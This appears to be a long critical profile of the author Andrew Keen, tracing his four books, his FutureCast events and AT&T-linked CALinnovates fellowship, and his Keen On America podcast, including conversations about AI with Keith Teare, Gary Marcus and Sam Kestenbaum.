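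The dates are a bigger problem for Keen's story. He writes that Kodak closed 13 factories and 130 photo labs and laid off 47,000 workers. Kodak counted those losses from 2003, and Instagram launched in October 2010. By the end of that year Kodak was already down to about 19,000 employees, from about 64,000 in 2003, so Instagram can't have caused most of those layoffs.

PopMatters blamed digital cameras, home printers and phones, which removed the need for film and developing. Sharing sites came later and could not have existed without these devices. Selinger added that Keen said little about the decisions of Kodak's managers. Those decisions probably mattered, because Fujifilm, Kodak's main rival, also lost its film business but survived by moving into other products.

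Keen could stop blaming Instagram and keep the weaker claim that people now take far more pictures while fewer people earn a living from them. Selinger quotes a better figure for this from the book, a 43 percent fall in the number of photographers and artists working for newspapers between 2000 and 2012. The newspapers' own troubles explain much of that fall, but the figure at least concerns people who took pictures for a living, which most of Kodak's workers did not.

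### FailCon and the reviews

Keen also describes FailCon, a San Francisco conference where entrepreneurs celebrate their failures. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive of Uber, boasted there that entertainment companies had sued his earlier file-sharing start-up, Scour, for $250 billion. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Internet Is Not the Answer' challenges 'the centers of digital power'*, Keen replied in the book that the real failure was the music industry's decline from $36 billion to $16 billion in a decade. He added that piracy had eliminated more than 71,000 jobs in the American music industry.

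The scene works well as satire because the people who lost their jobs weren't on stage. The jobs figure is less convincing. It matches a 2007 estimate by the Institute for Policy Innovation, a free-market think tank. In that estimate, well over half of the lost jobs were outside the music business. Scour went bankrupt in 2000 and could have caused only a small part of the damage.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the book left out. The Monitor's reviewer was favourable and thought Keen's closing proposals, more government intervention and a change of culture in Silicon Valley, seemed the least anyone could do. Andrew Leonard, in the Los Angeles Times review *Andrew Keen rages against the machine*, agreed that Silicon Valley was probably making inequality worse, but argued that globalization and deregulation were more to blame and had started long before Facebook. Keen had called internet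 users "victims rather than beneficiaries", but Leonard thought they were both.

In *An Internet to love and hate*, a review for Fortune, Philips (2014) argued that Keen barely counted benefits such as cheap books and free photography, which are worth something to millions of people. He also objected to the claim that people are "working for Facebook and Google for free", writing that by the same reasoning people who watch *American Idol* are working for Fox. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because Facebook's users, unlike the programme's viewers, make most of the content. Philips was a technology investor, so he had an interest in the argument, though no more than Keen had in selling the book.

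Keen was already moving toward remedies. On the TWiT podcast *This Week in Law 287* (2015), he called legislators and regulators "the adults in the room", a clear change from 2012. He said he would happily pay Google $10 or $15 a month if it stopped collecting his data. He also cited Ethan Zuckerman ("Zimmerman" in the transcript) for the idea that free, advertising-funded services were the internet's original sin. Zuckerman, an early Tripod employee, had once thought Keen was stuck in an "angry phase", but by then the two men agreed about a good deal.

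### *How to Fix the Future*

Keen's fourth book came out in early 2018 and is much more hopeful. He argues that people have tamed harmful technologies before and can do it again. Roberts (2018) lists his precedents in *How to Take the Internet Back From the Tech Companies*: the British mills that relied on child labour, the filthy slaughterhouses of New York and Chicago, and the American "chrome coffins", cars that killed people in crashes they might have survived. In each case public pressure and better engineering made the industry safer. Keen calls the lesson about what people can decide "More's Law", after Thomas More, who wrote *Utopia* (1516). The name is a pun on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

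He proposes five tools:

- **Regulation.** Keen interviewed Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner. She had ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple and fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service. The EU's highest court backed both decisions in 2024.
- **Competitive innovation.** New companies can win customers by treating them better. The nearest case is John Borthwick, whose firm Betaworks builds and funds start-ups, and who gave Keen a plan for taking back control of digital life.
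- **Social responsibility.** Technologists can work for the public as well as for investors, as Keen found "hacktivist" coders doing in Oakland, California.
- **Worker and consumer choice.** Keen wants new labour laws for gig workers, such as Uber's drivers, and attacks what YouTube and Spotify do to musicians. Roberts thought the entertainment industry could have written the attack.
- **Education.** Schools should teach what machines can't do. This is the vaguest of the five, and Roberts dismissed the chapter as filler.

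Roberts still called the book "truly important", but noted that it had few specific proposals beyond data privacy, gig work and a serious discussion of a universal basic income. The tools also depend on one another. Gig workers have little choice unless the law gives them some, and a start-up that respects privacy will struggle if its rivals can keep collecting data for free.

Estonians use a digital identity for most dealings with the state and, unlike prisoners in the Panopticon, can check which officials have looked at their records. Since *Digital Vertigo*, Keen had come to accept that institutions would hold a great deal of information about people, provided people could watch the institutions in turn. He was less sure about Singapore, whose government also collects a lot of data but answers less to its citizens.

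The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is encouraging, but Keen picked cases that ended well. They also took decades, as he acknowledged. Car crash deaths and child labor in mills were easy to see, but people rarely notice when a company misuses their data, so it may be harder to make them angry enough to demand a law.

### The Singapore lecture

Keen gave a short version of the book in a 2018 lecture in Singapore. According to Singapore Management University's *Fixing the future* (2018), he said that founders in the 1990s "thought we could give it away for free" and sell advertising, and that "It was a fraud model". "Fraud" is too strong, since he then admitted that the model had worked for Google and Facebook. His real complaint was that it worked by watching people. If "we" includes Audiocafe, the company may have hoped to earn part of its income from advertising, though the trade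 press of the time never mentioned this.

He also predicted that the big technology companies would meet the same fate as the American carmakers after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), because "when something is profoundly flawed it breaks". But Congress passed a safety law within a year of the book, and General Motors remained the world's largest car company for another four decades, so the example supports regulation much better than collapse.

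So far the technology companies have not collapsed either. Annual revenue at Facebook's parent company rose from about $41 billion in 2017 to about $165 billion in 2024. Keen's forecast that privacy would become valuable has proved more accurate. In 2021 Apple began making apps ask iPhone owners before tracking them, and Facebook's parent expected this to cost it about $10 billion in sales the following year. But Keen had expected innovators and entrepreneurs to make fortunes from privacy, and the company that profited was Apple, which was already a technology giant.

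### What changed across the four books

Keen mainly changed whom he blamed. In 2007 he complained that the public was giving content away or stealing it, but by 2018 his complaint was that founders had built companies on giving it away. He still objected to "free", but his later criticism is fairer, because Google had much more say in how the internet was funded than a teenager with a blog did.

Keen first looked to individuals for remedies and later to governments. In 2007 he told people to read newspapers and wanted to end anonymous posting. In 2012 he preferred the market to the law, but by 2015 he was calling for regulation. This was probably the right direction, given how badly his hopes for Google+ turned out. It also brought him closer to mainstream opinion, since by 2018 many politicians in Europe and America wanted to regulate the companies he criticized.

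Keen's tone softened between 2015, when he called Kalanick a "libertarian clown" in his book, and 2018, when he was travelling the world looking for people to admire. Even at his angriest, he hadn't wanted to abolish the internet. He told *Here & Now* that he hadn't soured on it, and he said in the debate with Hertz that shutting down Uber and Airbnb wasn't the answer.

Keen never gave up his belief that skilled people should be paid for their work. The belief is least prominent in *Digital Vertigo*, which is about private life, but he returned to it in 2015, when he called for businesses that "reward creative people", and again in 2018, when he defended musicians. In Singapore he still blamed incivility online on the loss of "the curator and the gatekeeper", much as he had 11 years earlier.

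Keen has four or five books, depending on whether *Tomorrows Versus Yesterdays* (2020) counts, since it is a collection of interviews rather than a new argument. First Things' *What Has Big Tech Done?*, an undated introduction to a podcast with Keen, lists four. The most likely next book is an updated *Cult of the Amateur*, which came up on his show in 2024. The original's 20th anniversary is in June 2027.

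## What are FutureCast and Keen On, and where does Keen work now?

Keen now works mainly as an interviewer. He publishes a conversation nearly every day on Keen On America, a podcast and newsletter, and one every few weeks on a second series, How to Fix Democracy. For several years he also ran FutureCast, a series of discussion evenings in Silicon Valley hosted by two large telecommunications companies.

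### FutureCast

Keen founded FutureCast in 2013, according to Wikipedia's article on him, and was its executive director. The telephone company AT&T and Ericsson, a Swedish maker of network equipment, hosted its events. They usually took place at the AT&T Foundry in Palo Alto, one of several centers where AT&T worked with suppliers to get new products to customers faster. Guests came by invitation and were mostly entrepreneurs, investors and technologists.

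Keen wrote about the early events for Techonomy, a media and conference company whose archive is now on Worth magazine's website. In December 2013 he described asking David Kirkpatrick, Techonomy's chief executive, whether Silicon Valley was still the center of innovation. Gavin Newsom, then California's lieutenant governor, appeared soon afterward and agreed that people should have to launch a start-up before entering politics. When Keen asked him what the end of privacy would mean for a politician, Newsom replied, "We never had it."

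Later guests included Nir Eyal, who wrote a guide to designing habit-forming products, according to Startup Grind. Jay-Z's audio engineer, Young Guru, was also a guest, and his talk became the podcast episode *Music, Disruption, and Culture with Young Guru*.

Nabavi's *The Science Fiction of Silicon Valley* gives the best account of a whole evening. Nabavi, a director of Women Who Code, first toured a small exhibition of start-ups, whose products included a virtual-reality headset for phones, a delivery drone, and a shirt that was supposed to carry power and data. Keen then interviewed David Hornik, a venture capitalist who said he received about 1,000 proposals a year and invested in about two companies.

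Hornik told his hosts that it was too early to invest in the "internet of things" (everyday objects connected to a network), which Ericsson had been promoting for years. He also avoided businesses that depended on regulators, and gave drones as an example even though a drone company was in the building. But Nabavi found most of the questions typical of what anyone would ask a venture capitalist, so Keen was less combative here than he could be.

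FutureCast probably ended between 2018 and 2020, though its absence from later biographies is weak evidence. A speaker's biography from a 2018 festival in Leuven, Belgium, still called Keen FutureCast's executive director. His biography in *How to Fix Democracy*, a Maxwell School event notice from October 2020, does not mention it, and neither do the notes for his show from 2024 to 2026. The pandemic would have interrupted FutureCast's evening events in any case.

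### AT&T and CALinnovates

Keen had another connection to AT&T through CALinnovates. Biographies from about 2015 and 2016, including one for the World Government Summit in Dubai, list him as a senior fellow there. In a press release, CALinnovates (2015) called itself a nonprofit "tech advocacy coalition" that worked with innovative companies in California.

That description leaves out AT&T, the group's most important member. Shaw (2018), in *AT&T Tied to Supposed Startup Group Lobbying Against Net Neutrality in California*, found that AT&T was one of 22 members, and that most of the others were obscure start-ups, small media companies and community groups. The group's founder had left soon after its launch to work in communications at AT&T. The group's contributions rose from $373,000 in 2013 to $1.7 million in 2014, when federal regulators were reconsidering net neutrality. The group argued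 against the strict rules that AT&T also opposed, and did not mention AT&T in its written comment.

CALinnovates would not tell Shaw how much of its money came from AT&T. Its director said many companies supported it because they valued its work. But AT&T later reported paying the group $100,000 in one quarter of 2018. On its website, CALinnovates lists having "delayed Net Neutrality" first among its victories.

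In November 2014 Keen told an industry audience that technology companies should not be trusted to look after the common good, according to Techonomy's *The Internet Is Not the Answer, Revisited* (2014). This took some courage, but it did not risk his relationship with AT&T. Google and Facebook generally favored net neutrality, so a telephone company could be happy to host someone who attacked them. How he treated AT&T and Ericsson themselves is a better test of his independence.

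There is little evidence on that, and it is not very encouraging. In January 2014 Keen moderated a panel at the Consumer Electronics Show with the chief executives of Ericsson and Qualcomm and a senior AT&T executive. He opened by asking whether the word "mobile" had become redundant, and he called the panel "all-star" in his articles about it. Someone in the audience, rather than Keen, asked whether people should be afraid of smart machines.

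However, Keen did not adopt all of CALinnovates' positions. The group counts the legalization of ride-sharing among its victories, while Keen's 2015 book attacked Uber and its chief executive. He also disclosed the connections, naming AT&T and Ericsson in his FutureCast articles and listing the fellowship in his biography. But a reader who saw the name CALinnovates would have had no reason to think of AT&T.

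All this makes Tkacik's 2012 guess that Keen had started out as a front man for cable and telephone companies a little less far-fetched, but doesn't confirm it. The AT&T connections date from after she wrote, and there is no known record of Keen lobbying for anyone or of what, if anything, the fellowship paid. Keen doesn't seem to have addressed her guess publicly.

### Keen On, from TechCrunch to Substack

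Keen On began on June 28, 2010, as part of TechCrunch TV, the technology news site's new video network. Tubefilter (2010) described it as a weekly debate show and Keen as one of a "handful of outsiders" among the site's regular writers. The show aired on Mondays, according to Adweek's *TechCrunch Launches TechCrunch TV*.

In November 2014 Keen took the show to Techonomy, where he became a contributing editor. The first guest, on November 5, was Walter Isaacson, Steve Jobs's biographer. In Techonomy's announcement (2014), Kirkpatrick said that he didn't always agree with Keen but that Keen's thinking helped "clarify big issues". Many of the guests that winter were executives, including the chief executive of SAP, which Keen's old biography had named as an investor in Audiocafe. Others were journalists, such as Barton Gellman, who had reported on Edward Snowden's leaks.

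The last Techonomy episode in the archive is from February 2015, and it is unclear where the show ran for the next four years. A biography from about 2018 on the website of Humanity in Action, an educational nonprofit, describes it as a TechCrunch show. Keen may have returned to TechCrunch, but it seems more likely that the biography was out of date.

By May 2019 the show was appearing on Literary Hub, a website about books, initially about once a week. Its first guest there was Jeff Jarvis, the journalist whose reply to Keen's 2006 essay was titled "Snobs.com". Keen tried to persuade him that the internet was bad for democracy. Guests at Techonomy had mostly talked about technology and business, but at Literary Hub Keen also interviewed people about populism, oligarchy and James Madison.

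The podcast's name changed several times. In October 2020 the Maxwell School called it Keen On Capitalism. It later went back to Keen On, and Keen On America was announced as a new series within it. By spring 2025 Keen On America had become the name of the whole show. Keen now publishes it on Substack, a newsletter service, where the show's description still said in November 2026 that paying subscribers would "soon" get material from the new series.

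The show is free to listen to, and Keen asks readers to support it by subscribing. This arrangement is better for a critic than FutureCast was, because the show doesn't depend much on any one subscriber.

### How many episodes?

According to the show's notes, it had "nearly 2,800 episodes" in February 2026 and "nearly 2,900" in May. These totals follow Keen's episode numbering, as the February notes refer to episodes 2793 and 2794 and the May notes to episode 2897. By November 7 he had reached episode 3090, an increase of about 300 in nine months, or slightly more than one a day.

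The total is meant to include every episode since 2010, but Keen does not explain how he counted the early years. He may have included every TechCrunch and Techonomy video, or estimated a starting number when he began numbering. The total is believable either way. Literary Hub alone has 79 pages of Keen On entries, with 16 on the last page. If the other pages are at least as full, the site has more than 1,200 entries, not counting anything from before 2019.

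The notes also call Keen On America "the most prolific intellectual interview show in the history of podcasting". Nobody seems to keep such a ranking, and it would depend heavily on which shows count as intellectual.

### How Keen makes the show

A typical episode is an interview of 35 minutes to an hour with someone who has just published a book. In one week of early 2026, the guests included historians of Prussia and of blackface and two critics of American healthcare, according to the show's Apple Podcasts listing. Keen usually adds a short essay, five "takeaways" and a reading list.

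While discussing an article that argued no job was safe, Keen said on February 15, 2025 that he was using AI more and more to summarize his interviews, and added, "I don't need a large editorial staff" (Keen On America, 2025). This is somewhat ironic, since he complained in 2007 that the internet was putting editors out of work. But he gives away his daily podcast, so he probably couldn't have paid for many editors anyway.

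An editor might have caught the errors in the same episode's transcript. It has "DeepSea" for DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, and "Q*" for o3, the model OpenAI had announced it would fold into GPT-5. The takeaways repeat the second mistake. It isn't certain that AI wrote them, but if it did, they would be a good example for the AI-age update of *Cult of the Amateur* that Keen and Masciotra discussed in 2024.

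### How to Fix Democracy

The Bertelsmann Foundation and Humanity in Action launched How to Fix Democracy with Keen in January 2019, according to Penguin Random House's *Bertelsmann Foundation Presents "How to Fix Democracy" Video and Podcast Series*. The foundation is the American offshoot of a German one that holds a large share of Bertelsmann, the media group that owns Penguin Random House, the publisher of *The Cult of the Amateur*. Keen has defended publishers since 2006, so this sponsor fits his views better than AT&T did.

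How to Fix Democracy began with the question of why democracy was failing to deliver in Europe and North America. Its fifth season covered American history from the First World War to the years after the Second, with several episodes on Franklin Roosevelt. On the show in 2026, Keen interviewed an anthropologist about the end of Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary, and the novelist John Ralston Saul about Canada. The most recent of these interviews, on October 5, was with Eric Liu, who runs a group that promotes active citizenship.

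Keen's show calls him a filmmaker because he directed, wrote and narrated a documentary with the same title as the series, *How to Fix Democracy*, which the same two organizations presented. Humanity in Action's *How to Fix Democracy Documentary* describes a three-part film about the rise of illiberal populism and how to resist it, with dozens of interviews shot in Europe and the United States. It came out online in early July 2020 with a live discussion hosted by Humanity in Action (2020). No other film by Keen is known. In February 2026 the show's notes also listed him as a "Silicon Valley entrepreneur", but by the spring they listed only "writer and filmmaker".

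### The weekly argument with Keith Teare

Most weekends Keen talks to Keith Teare, a British-American entrepreneur who co-founded TechCrunch and now runs an investment-data company. They discuss Teare's newsletter, *That Was the Week*, which opens with an editorial and collects the week's technology news. Teare is nearly always optimistic, and Keen's role is to question him.

In the February 2025 episode, Teare praised a speech in Paris by the American vice president, J.D. Vance, who had told European governments to think more about AI's opportunities and less about its safety. Teare thought people had come to see technology as good. Keen replied that people in Palo Alto, where Teare was speaking from, had always seen it that way, and that universities and book publishers were if anything moving in the other direction. He also asked why an "America First" politician would want Europe to have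 strong AI companies. Teare answered that Vance didn't expect European companies to compete, and wanted Europe open so that American companies could sell there.

Teare also speaks from experience building software. In February 2026 he told Keen that he had stopped using a program he had written because OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) did the job better. This account is more useful than most predictions about AI and software, though it is one man's experience and he invests in the industry.

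Keen returned to his old subjects in a conversation about publishers, probably in the summer of 2025. The investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about whether AI agents should have to identify themselves when they collect material from websites. Teare argued that readers, publishers and AI companies could all win if chatbots linked to their sources. Keen wrote on Keen On America that you should check your pockets when somebody in Silicon Valley says "win-win".

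In his notes, he makes a good objection to Teare's plan. Chatbots appeal to people because they save them the trouble of reading the original article, so a chatbot's owner has little reason to send them there. He also rejects Teare's view that only bad publishers had failed, because local newspapers lost their business however good they were. In 2007 Keen had wanted to end anonymous posting, and the same question now applied to machines. But he was gloomier this time, and said that "nobody cares about trust anymore". If he is right, requiring agents to identify themselves would help publishers less than supporters of the idea hope.

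### Work, boredom and history

Keen and Teare disagree most clearly in Keen On America's *That Sounds Incredibly Boring* (May 10, 2026). Teare imagined a future in which AI provides the necessities, nobody works unless they want to, and government fades until people hardly notice it. Keen said it sounded "incredibly boring" and that he wouldn't want to live there.

The future Teare describes resembles the passage from Marx that Keen mocked in 2006, in which people hunt in the morning and criticize after dinner. Keen knows Teare was a communist activist, and in the 2025 episode he joked that he had nearly called him Marx. In 2006 Keen objected that amateurs with so much freedom would produce bad work, but in the episode he complained that he would be bored.

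This is a weak reason to reject a society in which everyone has enough to eat, especially from a man who enjoys his job. It would not persuade somebody who cleans offices at night. A better question in the notes is who would control the change and whether they would share anyone else's values. Teare thinks a small number of people make history and most people receive it. If so, the owners of the machines would have to choose to provide for everybody else, and Teare told Keen that you can't be confident about human decisions.

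Keen also dismissed the "ridiculous hysteria about AI", meaning both the promise of abundance and the fear that AI will wipe out civilization. He took this view from an earlier guest, the podcaster Patrick Wyman, who argues that history is mostly unintended and that no civilization is inevitable. The notes add the example of Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrongly predicted that population growth would soon exhaust the world's resources.

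The argument supports humility more than calm. If people are bad at predicting where history will go, Keen can't be very sure that AI is "just one chapter" of it either. Wyman's history is also full of civilizations that failed. Keen himself made the opposite mistake from Ehrlich's when he thought Google had overpaid for YouTube.

### Who AI is for

Keen has been more sympathetic to critics of the AI companies. In 2024 he interviewed Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur who had just published *Taming Silicon Valley*. Marcus argued that billionaires such as Sam Altman of OpenAI were building AI for their own benefit, and that the public should insist that it work for everyone. In his introduction on Keen On America, Keen said that few experts had been as "outspoken or prescient".

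Marcus is best known for doubting how far systems like ChatGPT can go, but this argument doesn't depend on those doubts, because who controls AI matters more as AI becomes more capable. The argument is also close to Keen's own in *How to Fix the Future*.

A more unusual episode, number 3090, came out on November 7, 2026. The guest was Sam Kestenbaum, who had written in *Harper's* about Americans who use ChatGPT to summon spirits. Kestenbaum met some of them at a convention in a Los Angeles airport hotel. He reported that most do not think the machine is alive. They believe that the spirits were always there, and that a chatbot reaches them much as a Ouija board or an AM radio does. He thought the speed was new, since a message that once took all night to spell out now arrives in seconds.

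Keen was not impressed. In *An AI Communion of Saints* (2026), his essay for the episode, he wrote that he suspected AI was "a digital replica of traditional faith". He also pointed out that Alvin Toffler had written about speed in *Future Shock* in 1970.

This fairly describes the people at the hotel, who had mostly attached a new device to old beliefs. Applied to AI in general, it is a much larger claim, and a few spiritualists are not much evidence for it. The answer about speed doesn't quite work either. Toffler was writing about how fast society changes, and that he did so in 1970 doesn't mean an instant reply has no effect on a believer. Somebody with a Ouija board usually needs company and has to stop eventually, but a believer can use a chatbot alone at three in the morning.

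Keen has described himself on the show as moving from "tech pessimism to cautious optimism", but he was talking about America's future, not AI. He doesn't seem to have taken a clear position on the calls in 2026 to slow AI development. His remark about hysteria suggests he would have little patience with the most alarmed versions, but his praise for Marcus suggests he would like the companies to have less power. He may well have said more on air, since the show has a new episode almost every day.
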